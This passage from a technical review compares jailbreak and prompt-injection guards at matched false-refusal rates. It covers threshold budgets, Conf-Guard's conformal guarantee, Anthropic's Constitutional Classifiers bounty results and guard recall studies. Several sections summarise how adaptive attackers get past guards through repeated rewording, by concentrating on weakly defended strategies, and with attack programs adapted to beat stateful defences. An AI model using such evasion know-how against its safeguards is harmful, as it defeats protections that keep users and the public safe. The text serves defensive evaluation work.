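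Conversation-level rates can be very high at a threshold meant for single prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) counts a conversation as flagged if any turn is. At its fixed threshold, one classifier flagged every benign conversation. The paper's detector, JDPI, flagged 51% when it read each user turn alone and 22% when it also read the user's earlier turns. The percentages are consistent with a test of 82 benign conversations, so each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Still, testers could not have used single-prompt rates to predict the effect of adding earlier turns, so they need to run whole conversations.

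The same arithmetic applies to several guards reading one prompt. Two independent guards at 1% FPR each would together flag 1.99% of benign prompts. Karne's best pair flagged 1.8%, so the two guards made few of the same mistakes. Comparing such a pair with a single guard at 1% would allow the pair almost twice as many false refusals. Karne therefore also reset the thresholds so that each pair flagged 1% in total.

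### Dividing one budget

If the false-refusal budget covers the model's refusals too, the tester should subtract those first. Suppose the budget is 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, or 100 refusals, and the model refuses 30 on its own. The guard may block 70 of the prompts that the model answers, so the tester sets its threshold at the 71st-highest score among those prompts. The guard can also block any of the 30 prompts that the model refuses without raising the total.

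The simplest approach with several guards is to divide the false-refusal budget equally, so two guards sharing a budget of 1% would get 0.5% each. This keeps the total within 1% however their mistakes overlap, because the share of harmless prompts flagged by either guard can't exceed the sum of the two separate shares. If their mistakes do overlap, some of the budget goes unused. For example, if each guard flags 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts and 20 of those are the same, the total is 80 rather than the 100 allowed. The tester can then lower both thresholds together until the guards flag 100 different prompts between them, and check the rate on new data.

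Splitting the false-refusal budget equally between guards may not catch the most attacks. If one guard catches many more attacks per false refusal, it should get more of the budget. Choosing the split this way requires attack data, which must be separate from the attacks in the final test.

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of division in Conf-Guard, but to limit missed attacks. If every detector has to flag a conversation before the system halts it, one detector's miss lets the attack through, so they divide the allowed misses among the detectors. If any detector can halt the conversation, no division is needed. The allowed false refusals, by contrast, need to be divided when any guard can block, but not when all of them must agree.

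### Stages that only escalate

In many two-stage systems, a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can flag far more traffic than the false-refusal limit allows, because only the second can refuse. If the first stage escalates a share e of benign traffic and the second refuses a share s of that, the system refuses e × s of benign traffic. In Anthropic's production test, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

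When both stages must flag a request, their combined FPR can't exceed that of either stage alone. For an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage by itself to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They could then let the first stage escalate enough requests to include the vast majority of known attacks, without the whole system flagging more than 0.1% of WildChat. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

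*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement, called confirmation, from screening. In screening, the first stage's flags are final and the second stage checks only what the first one passed. Either stage can then cause a refusal, so they must share the budget. The paper also corrects an earlier implementation that calculated costs for confirmation but decisions for screening, and whose results therefore described neither system.

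Some systems can escalate a flagged request to a person instead of refusing it, so the flag rate alone can miss a change in refusals. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defense for AI agents that use outside tools. Adding a language model as a review stage changed none of the 5,000 flag decisions, and the share of benign requests flagged stayed at about 12%. But the share of benign requests refused without human review rose from 1.5% to 4.7%.

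### What counts as one refusal?

Even a correct percentage is hard to interpret without its unit. The table shows what happens if each check has a 0.1% chance of a false flag and the checks are independent:

| Unit (invented examples) | Checks | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.1% |
| One conversation of 10 prompts | 10 | 1.0% |
| One response, checked after each of 20 sentences | 20 | 2.0% |
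| One user who sends 300 prompts in a month | 300 | 26% |
| One document with 402 windows | 402 | 33% |

The user figure is the least realistic because the same few users tend to get many of the false refusals. A company can measure this figure directly from its logs.

Testers should report every false refusal rate with its unit (prompt, response, conversation, document or user) and the typical number of checks per unit. For example, they might report that benign conversations had a median length of six prompts, and that the defended system refused at least once in 0.8% of them, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. Counts per prompt also need a rule for retries. If someone asks a harmless question in three different wordings and is refused each time, three prompts were refused but only one person went without an answer.

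## How large should the budget be, and can attack success be fixed instead?

On a service that handles a million requests a day, a 1% budget allows about 10,000 false refusals daily. Published comparisons use budgets from 0.05% to 5%. The right size depends mainly on how rare attacks are and how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false refusal. Some researchers instead fix the share of attacks that a defense must stop, then compare false refusals.

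### Budgets in use

Research papers on detectors mostly set the budget at 5% or 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% because earlier detector papers did, and 1% as a stricter setting closer to deployment. Karne allows 1% of prompts, and Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem compare conversation monitors at 5% of conversations. Small test sets are one likely reason for the larger budgets. The Conf-Guard test sets contain 86 to 208 benign conversations, so a budget of 0.1% would allow less than one false refusal.

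Companies that run chatbots aim for lower refusal rates. The two Anthropic systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues list that increase among the reasons the earlier version was hard to deploy.

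Jacob and colleagues, who study prompt injection, report results at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. They doubt that any model provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use, as PromptGuard did at its default threshold.

### How many flags are real attacks?

Suppose that 100 of the million daily requests are attacks and that the guard catches 80 of them. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the share of flags that are real attacks is

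π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

| Budget | Benign requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 14% |

Even at an FPR of 0.05%, about six of every seven flags are false. The FPR would have to fall to 0.008% for half the flags to be correct.

The table makes small budgets look better than they are, because a real guard catches fewer attacks as its threshold rises. PromptShield caught 65.3% of injections at 0.1% FPR but only 47.5% at 0.05%. At those rates, halving the budget raises the share of flags that are real attacks from 6.1% to only 8.7%. The result also depends heavily on π, which companies can only estimate. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, 89% of flags at a 0.1% budget would be real attacks.

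These low shares may be acceptable if a flag leads only to one refusal. At 0.1%, the 1,000 people refused each day lose one answer each, and most will never notice a pattern.

Human review is more demanding. If each flag takes three minutes to check, a 1% budget creates about 500 hours of work a day, enough for 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A 0.1% budget would require only seven people. At 1%, reviewers would also see about 125 false alarms for every real attack, and might start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

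Banning an account after one flag would be worse still. At a 0.1% budget, the company could ban up to 1,000 innocent customers a day to remove at most 80 attackers. If false flags were independent, waiting for three flags would cut the chance of a ban from 26% to 0.4% for a customer who sends 300 harmless prompts in a month. But false flags cluster, so a toxicologist could still get three in an afternoon.

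### The budget that minimizes cost

A developer who can put a cost on each kind of error can calculate the best budget. Let N_b and N_a be the numbers of benign requests and attacks, c_f the cost of a false refusal and c_m the cost of a missed attack. If the guard catches a share t(f) of attacks at a false positive rate of f, the total cost is

c_f N_b f + c_m N_a (1 − t(f)).

Raising f by a tiny amount df adds c_f N_b df in false refusals and saves c_m N_a t′(f) df in missed attacks, where t′(f) is the slope of the ROC curve. A smooth ROC curve that gets steadily flatter has its lowest cost where these amounts are equal:

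t′(f) = (c_f × N_b) / (c_m × N_a).

The curve is steeper to the left of that point, so raising the false-refusal budget there stops enough additional attacks to justify the additional false refusals. To the right, it stops too few.

The same condition appears in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, a paper about medical tests. Some researchers choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. The slope equals 1 at that threshold. With 100 attacks in a million requests, this choice minimizes cost only if one missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false refusals. The paper argues that researchers should state their cost ratio instead of using J by default.

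PromptShield's published results are detailed enough for a worked example. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% FPR would add about 4,000 false refusals a day and catch 22.5 more attacks, or one more attack for every 178 false refusals. The same calculation for each step gives the cheapest of the four measured settings:

| Cost of a missed attack, in false refusals | Cheapest setting | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
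| Under 11 | No detector | 0% |
| 11 to 28 | 0.05% FPR | 47.5% |
| 28 to 178 | 0.1% FPR | 65.3% |
| 178 to 714 | 0.5% FPR | 87.8% |
| Over 714 | 1% FPR | 94.8% |

A severe harm therefore justifies a larger false-refusal budget. Missing an attack that could help someone make a nerve agent is surely worse than 714 false refusals. Even the smallest budget may be too large when a missed attack would only produce an obscene poem.

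Anthropic's classifiers guard against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, yet they have one of the smallest budgets in use. This can be consistent with the cost rule, which fixes the slope, because a good guard's curve flattens early and reaches that slope at a low FPR. A guard that already catches 99% of attacks at 0.1% FPR can gain at most one percentage point by raising its FPR to 1%. In the million-request example, that would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were at least as bad as 9,000 false refusals.

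Comparing the harm of missed attacks and false refusals can also settle the choice between the invented Guards A and B. Guard B at 0.5% FPR misses 30 of the 100 attacks. Guard A at 4% FPR misses 10 but refuses 35,000 more harmless requests a day. Guard A is the better choice only if a missed attack is worse than 1,750 false refusals.

### When the costs are uncertain

Few developers could say whether a missed attack is as bad as 200 false refusals or 2,000. Some false refusals are also worse than others. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's own refusal by rephrasing, while a guard's block keeps the input from reaching the model.

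*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. The researchers set each detector's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. False positives on harmless security questions got a weight of only 2, because the researchers were willing to flag some of them. The validation data contained one set of ordinary prompts and one of attacks, so the weights give a slope of 50/5, or 10. At 100 attacks per million requests, that slope would make a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false refusals.

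They had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, which implies 200 false refusals, and changed it because the detectors missed too many attacks. The paper reports both versions:

| The probe selected for further tests | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

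Changing the weight also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest weighted error with a weight of 5 and the eighth-lowest with a weight of 1. Its error rates were the same in both cases because it has no threshold to adjust.

Kramár's group also tried hard limits on false positives, but found the results confusing because scores jumped when a detector crossed a limit. That is a fair objection to a pass-or-fail budget, since false-positive rates of 0.99% and 1.01% are practically the same. The objection matters less in a matched comparison, where every guard has the same budget.

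Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, treat this uncertainty as normal and compare classifiers by the convex hull of their ROC curves. Each classifier on the hull is the best choice for some combination of costs and attack rates, so testers can drop the others. For jailbreak defenses, testers can more simply report detection at several budgets, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, so that readers can apply their own costs. They should still name one as the main budget in advance.

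### Fixing the share of attacks stopped

The tester can instead set every guard to catch the same share of the same attacks, say 90%, and compare how many harmless requests each one flags. The PARDEN results were in this form.

Fixing attack success instead of false refusals still requires choosing a level. If the ROC curves of Guards A and B are straight lines between their two known points, B has to flag 0.5% of benign prompts to catch 70% of attacks, and A has to flag about 2%. To catch 80%, A has to flag about 3% and B 4%. Which guard ranks higher therefore depends on the level chosen, as it does when the tester fixes false refusals.

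Conf-Guard applies the same idea to setting a threshold, and needs only attacks for calibration. After each turn, it scores the conversation so far, with low scores for suspicious ones, and halts the conversation if the score is at or below a threshold λ. The developer chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop, and collects n malicious conversations with labels for the last turn that the user may safely see. The threshold is the lowest λ for which at least

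⌈(n + 1)γ⌉

of the n conversations end in time. A conversation in which the model never gives a harmful reply counts as ending in time. With 416 conversations and γ = 90%, 376 have to end in time and 40 may be missed.

If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with the calibration ones, the probability that the user sees no harmful reply is at least γ. The proof is the conformal ranking argument with attacks in place of benign prompts, and the guarantee again holds on average over possible calibration sets. The guarantee limits attack success to 1 − γ but doesn't limit false refusals, so a defense that halts every conversation at the start would satisfy it.

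The method works with few attacks. Fifteen malicious conversations are enough for any γ up to 15/16, or about 94%. In one experiment, 60 conversations gave nearly the same results as 416.

### What Conf-Guard's guarantee costs

Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on six data sets. For four of them, one language model played the user and another played the chatbot. The user model either followed 13 published multi-turn attack strategies or asked ordinary questions. The other two sets combine attack prompts written by people with benign conversations from WildChat. Half the sets use a chatbot instructed to comply, so that its refusals don't hide attacks that the guard misses. Across 78 combinations of data set, classifier and setting, the researchers found no violation of the guarantee beyond sampling error.

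The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from the language models themselves. Three people checked a tenth of the attack conversations in three of the sets and agreed with the labels 95.5% of the time.

The table shows results for the compliant chatbot, with WildGuard as the underlying classifier. The second column gives the γ at which Conf-Guard halted about 5% of benign conversations.

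| Source of conversations | γ at 5% false refusals | Attack success at 1% | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written attacks, WildChat | 44.5% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Gemini models | 85.5% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT models | 97.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

A developer willing to halt 5% of benign conversations could promise to stop 97% of attacks like those in the last row, but only 44.5% of attacks like the human-written ones in the first row. Even with 15% false refusals, 19.1% of the human-written attacks succeeded, so stopping 90% of them would require a false-refusal rate above 15%. The first row is probably the better guide to real use, because its benign conversations came from real users. It is also the least precise, because its test had only 89 attacks and 89 benign conversations.

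Conf-Guard also adds a score for how much the current turn differs from known benign turns. At a 5% false-refusal rate, 62.9% of the human-written attacks succeeded against WildGuard alone, compared with 47.2% against Conf-Guard. On the Gemini set, the rates were 13.0% for WildGuard alone and 12.5% for Conf-Guard, a difference of one conversation out of 208.

Zhang's group then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on ten of the attack strategies and testing on the other three, using the Gemini set with the compliant chatbot. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, such as when Llama Prompt Guard 2 was the classifier. This was a fairly mild change, because the three unseen strategies were also published ones and the same model carried them out. A real attacker would look for whichever strategy the guard handles worst.

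### Which rate should be fixed?

The case for fixing attack success is that a defense exists to stop attacks, and a false-refusal budget doesn't limit how many succeed. At the same false-positive rate of 0.05%, PromptShield caught 47.5% of injections and PromptGuard caught 1.5%. A company that has to show a regulator how well its safeguards work needs a measure of attack success.

Zhang's group also argues that a developer could make conversations exchangeable by hiring red teams at random from a fixed pool. That is right, but the guarantee then covers only the next team drawn from that pool, and the people who attack the product may be very different from that team.

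The main objection to fixing attack success is that attackers can choose their methods. Suppose a guard stops 98% of attacks made with each of nine methods and 18% of those made with a tenth. It stops 90% of attacks when all ten methods are used equally. Once attackers learn which method works and use only that one, it stops 18%, although neither the guard nor its threshold has changed.

No participant in the paid testing program for Anthropic's two-stage system found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

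False-refusal rates also vary with the prompts, as MTK's did between curated prompts and real users' prompts. But ordinary users aren't searching for harmless prompts that the guard will refuse, so a threshold set on recent traffic should keep the false-refusal rate fairly stable until the product or its users change.

A false-refusal rate is also much easier to check after deployment than an attack success rate. In the million-request example with a 0.1% budget, reviewers can read a sample of the 1,080 flagged requests and estimate how many were harmless. To estimate attack success, they would have to look for the 20 missed attacks among the 998,920 unflagged requests.

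It is better to compare defenses at a fixed false-refusal rate and measure attack success separately for each attack family. A tester with saved scores can also report the false-refusal rate at 90% detection without rerunning anything. A deployer can set limits on both rates, such as at most 0.1% false refusals and at least 80% detection in every family, and reject any guard that has no threshold meeting both.

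Anthropic's two-stage system uses each rule at a different stage. Cunningham's group set the first classifier's threshold on attack data and let it send about 10% of all traffic to the second classifier, because a false flag at the first stage only uses some extra computation. They set the second classifier's threshold on benign data, because its flags lead to refusals.

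## What have comparisons at matched false-refusal rates found?

A threshold sweep over saved attacks can't show how an attacker would adjust to each setting. The most informative comparisons first set each defense's false-refusal rate and then let people or programs attack it. Few researchers have done this, because it takes much more work than rescoring saved attacks.

### Attackers who adjust to the defense

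Suppose a guard catches 90% of an attacker's rewordings of a harmful request, or 98% at a stricter threshold. If it catches each rewording independently with probability d, the chance that at least one of k rewordings gets past it is 1 − dᵏ:

| Rewordings tried (invented example) | Guard catches 90% | Guard catches 98% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

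A sweep over saved attacks gives only the top row, where the stricter threshold lowers the attacker's chance of success by 8 percentage points. The reduction is 55 points with 20 attempts and almost zero with 200. Tests on saved attacks can therefore misrepresent both how much protection a guard gives and how much a stricter threshold adds. Attackers who learn from each failure may need fewer attempts than the table shows.

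*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* tests a defense designed to stop persistent attackers. The defense is stateful, meaning it compares each query with earlier ones, and it can block a whole group of similar queries. Two published attack programs, run unchanged, got 77% and 80% of harmful requests past an ordinary guard, but only 0% and 9% past the stateful defense. After the researchers adapted both programs to the stateful defense, those figures rose to 97% and 100%.

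The researchers also varied how similar two queries had to be for the defense to group them, and they adapted the attack to each setting. A lower threshold made the defense block more benign queries, and a higher one let more attacks through. Someone who tested only the unchanged attack programs would have concluded that the usual setting stopped nearly everything.

The stateful defense and the ordinary guard weren't compared at matched false-refusal rates, since the stateful defense blocked 3.5% of benign queries and the ordinary guard blocked 0.35%. A stricter ordinary guard might have stopped more of the unchanged attacks. The mismatch doesn't weaken the main result, because the adapted attacks succeeded against the stateful defense even though it blocked more benign queries.

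Results also depend on which attack the tester chooses. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two automated searches against the same guard model. One tried a median of 24 candidates per goal and succeeded in 19% of attempts, while the other tried 720 and succeeded in 3%. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attack templates almost never worked. Adaptive and persuasive attacks accounted for 94% of confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5.

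Tehabsim and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and the detectors they did test would probably catch fewer attacks from someone trying to evade them. A fair test with adaptive attackers would use the same attackers, number of queries and feedback for every defense.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published a series of tests with human attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guards trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The 2025 version used one classifier to check requests and another to check replies as the model wrote them.

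Sharma and colleagues first offered rewards for breaking a prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so this result alone doesn't show that the prototype could tell attacks from ordinary use.

A second test on a sample of the participants' queries gives better evidence. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time when the model had only its own safety training and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers added. Randomly refusing 44% of requests, which matches the classifiers' false-refusal rate, would have left attack success at about 8%. The classifiers therefore did much better than random refusal, though few companies would accept a false-refusal rate that high.

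An improved version with the same rules refused less traffic, about 1.74%, and even fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded against it. The drop in successful attacks may not mean the new version is harder to attack, because participants had written those attacks for the prototype, and attacks adjusted to one classifier often fail against another for that reason alone. Sharma and colleagues give the same warning about their result.

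The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of its two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives: an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. This system lowered the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

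Sharma and colleagues also tested three classifiers made by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions. All three blocked fewer jailbreaks and added more refusals than the trained classifiers, so the trained classifiers' better results can't be explained by greater strictness. In separate tests at fixed false-positive rates, detection generally improved with classifier size and the amount of training data.

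Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. It counted 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions and who together held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Nobody could have predicted how long that would take from the 4.4% success rate on synthetic attacks.

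### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues compared the older two-classifier design with the exchange classifier and with two systems that screen exchanges first. The two-stage system screens them with a smaller classifier, while the production system uses a linear probe whose score also counts toward the final decision.

The older design, the exchange classifier and the second stage of the two-stage system were each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. No WildChat rate is reported for the production system. Participants in a rewards program then attacked each system. An attack counted as a serious finding if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

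| System | Serious findings | Queries | Findings per million queries (95% interval) | Production refusals | Relative compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

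I calculated the intervals from the counts with the exact Poisson method, and they all overlap. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the older design, it would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time by chance. For the production system, the probability is about 15%. Even combined, the three newer systems, with 8 findings in 993,000 queries, don't differ significantly from the older design at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.07).

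The true uncertainty is larger because findings aren't independent. One skilled participant can produce several findings, and a change in who takes part could affect the rate as much as a change in the classifier. If the exchange classifier really halves the rate of serious findings, a test would need roughly 2.6 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly four times the number used against the older design.

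The older design refused more queries in production than any of the newer systems, so the newer systems' lower rates of serious findings don't come from refusing more. Loosening the older design to match their refusal rates could only have helped attackers. The comparison between the production and two-stage systems is less clear, because the production system had the lower rate of findings but also refused more queries.

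The tests also used different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system therefore give the cleanest comparison, and their rates were almost identical.

But Anthropic changed the rewards program between those two tests. It raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better information and higher rewards should make findings more common, while lower payments for partial attacks might discourage some participants. These changes could have hidden a real difference between the systems or made them appear to differ when they didn't.

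The query counts also depend partly on the defense. To exclude people who weren't really attacking, Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A more lenient classifier would exclude more people under this rule, which would lower the query count and could raise the apparent rate of findings.

### The 87% drop in refusals

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the production system, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", which had a rate of 0.38%. This isn't a matched comparison, because the two systems have different refusal rates.

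The two systems had different thresholds and rules about forbidden content. The 0.38% figure came from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, while the 0.05% figure came from individual queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If every conversation had five queries and refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would become 0.25% per conversation. The 0.38-point rise was also too small to distinguish from chance in that sample, so any percentage reduction calculated from it is very uncertain.

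The refusal rates in the table are a better comparison. Anthropic's new implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so 0.050% is a drop of about 32%. The comparison is still imperfect because the production system's rate comes from running the classifiers in the background, while the older system's comes from its first week of deployment. But both rates measure refusals of production queries, and both systems cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most of the advertised drop therefore seems to come from changes in thresholds, training and measurement rather than from the new architecture.

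The production system used about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. This reduction is easier to establish because measuring it doesn't depend on a few successful attacks.

### Combining probes and classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues also tested individual classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human attackers, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5.

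Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave the lowest attack success, lower even than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which used more compute. The researchers attribute this to the probe making different mistakes from the larger classifier. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test attacks, which makes the results look somewhat too good. This probably matters little for the probe combination, since equal weights worked nearly as well.

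When the probe sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, the two together stopped more attacks than the larger classifier alone at the same WildChat refusal rate. They also used about one hundredth of the compute.

There are two reasons to be cautious. The probe flagged more benign science questions than the separate classifiers did, so matching false-refusal rates on WildChat didn't match them for scientists. The attackers also probably developed many of the saved attacks against systems without a probe. If so, those attacks had already been selected for getting past separate classifiers, which would favor the probe. The live test of the production system is a useful check, but it had too few findings to show how large that advantage was.

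A cascade can also save compute without improving the trade-off. *CT0* (2026) tests a fast detector that sends uncertain requests to a slower language-model judge. The cascade caught 93.0% of harmful requests and flagged 15.2% of benign ones, while the judge alone caught 96.3% and flagged 14.3%. The test used only 210 benign prompts, so the gap in false positives is about two prompts. The cascade's main benefit was that the judge read only about a third of the requests.

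The figures for the fast detector suggest that the judge added little even there:

| Setting in *CT0* | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast detector, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Fast detector, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |

The cascade caught 5.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the fast detector did at a threshold of 0.3, but it also flagged more than twice as many benign ones. Mixing the detector's two settings to flag 14.8% of benign requests would catch about 94.5% of harmful ones, the same as the cascade. A buyer could have got that result by lowering the detector's threshold, without using the judge.

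### Guards on the requests a model answers

Guards often catch requests that the model would have refused anyway, so Karne measured recall separately for requests the model answers and requests it refuses. If the model answers a share A of harmful requests, and the guard catches a share R of those, the share that still gets an answer is A(1 − R). Recall on requests the model refuses doesn't affect this share.

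Karne used a language model to rewrite 647 harmful requests, producing blunt and indirect versions that asked for the same thing. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, responded to each version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests and agreed that at least 97 had kept their original intent.

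Seven guards then screened the requests, each at a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. A request leaks if the guard fails to flag a version that the model answers. The last column counts leaks among the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Guard at 1% FPR | Indirect requests flagged | Recall, model refuses | Recall, model answers | Leaks out of 344 |
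|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Without a guard, the model answered 53% of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect requests but lowered the share answered only to about 50%, while gpt-oss-safeguard lowered it to about 24%. The ranking of guards also changes slightly by this measure, because the attention probe flagged more indirect requests than Qwen3Guard did but fewer of those the model answered without a guard.

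AUROC would have predicted these results poorly. On the indirect requests, the attention probe had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard (0.92 versus 0.86), but gpt-oss-safeguard caught more than twice as many of the requests that mattered.

Guards may catch fewer of the requests the model answers partly because those requests are milder, but Karne's results don't support this as the whole explanation. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 86% of the 344 requests. The four text guards' combined recall was also lower on answered requests in all eight categories of harm. The pattern appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, too, although gpt-oss-safeguard caught answered and unanswered requests about equally often among that model's indirect requests.

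A guard's recall on answered requests depends on the model it protects, so these figures aren't fixed properties of the guards. The division between answered and refused requests is also a little arbitrary, because a model that refuses a request eight times might answer it on the ninth.

### What happened at other thresholds

Karne reset the thresholds for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Leaks fell as the guards became stricter, but the best guard changed twice:

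| Leaks out of 344 | 0.1% FPR | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 298 | 221 | 177 | 133 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 238 | 162 | 112 | 108 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 302 | 245 | 164 | 103 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 297 | 259 | 208 | 130 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 330 | 321 | 309 | 294 |

WildGuard leaked least at false-refusal rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, and gpt-oss-safeguard leaked least at 1% and 2%. The 5% comparison slightly favors WildGuard because gpt-oss-safeguard's actual rate was only 4.0%, but that gap is probably too small to explain WildGuard's lead.

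The paper gives two leak counts for gpt-oss-safeguard at a 1% false-refusal rate, 153 in the main results and 162 in the sweep. Karne doesn't explain the difference, but noise is a likely cause. The guard generates reasoning before its verdict, and its scores cluster so close to 1 that the threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over WildGuard at 1% is therefore tentative.

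The choice of benign prompts also affected the ranking. When Karne set the thresholds to flag 1% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of WildChat, WildGuard leaked 258 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard leaked 270. All seven guards leaked more than they had with WildChat, because LMSYS-Chat-1M required higher thresholds.

Guards with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat also differed in how often they flagged XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Of the 250 prompts, WildGuard flagged none (95% interval 0–1.5%), Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 4.0% (95% interval about 2–7%). A buyer who wants to avoid blocking such prompts might therefore prefer WildGuard, even though it missed more harmful requests at the 1% setting.

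Retraining helped more than changing the threshold. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, then reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of WildChat. On new requests that the model answered, recall rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data lowered that figure to 1.1% and recall to 89%. The original guard reached only 68% recall when allowed to flag 10% of WildChat.

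The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for the original. Adding training examples and penalizing changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text reduced this to 4.8%. A comparison based only on WildChat would not have shown this increase in false flags over the original guard.

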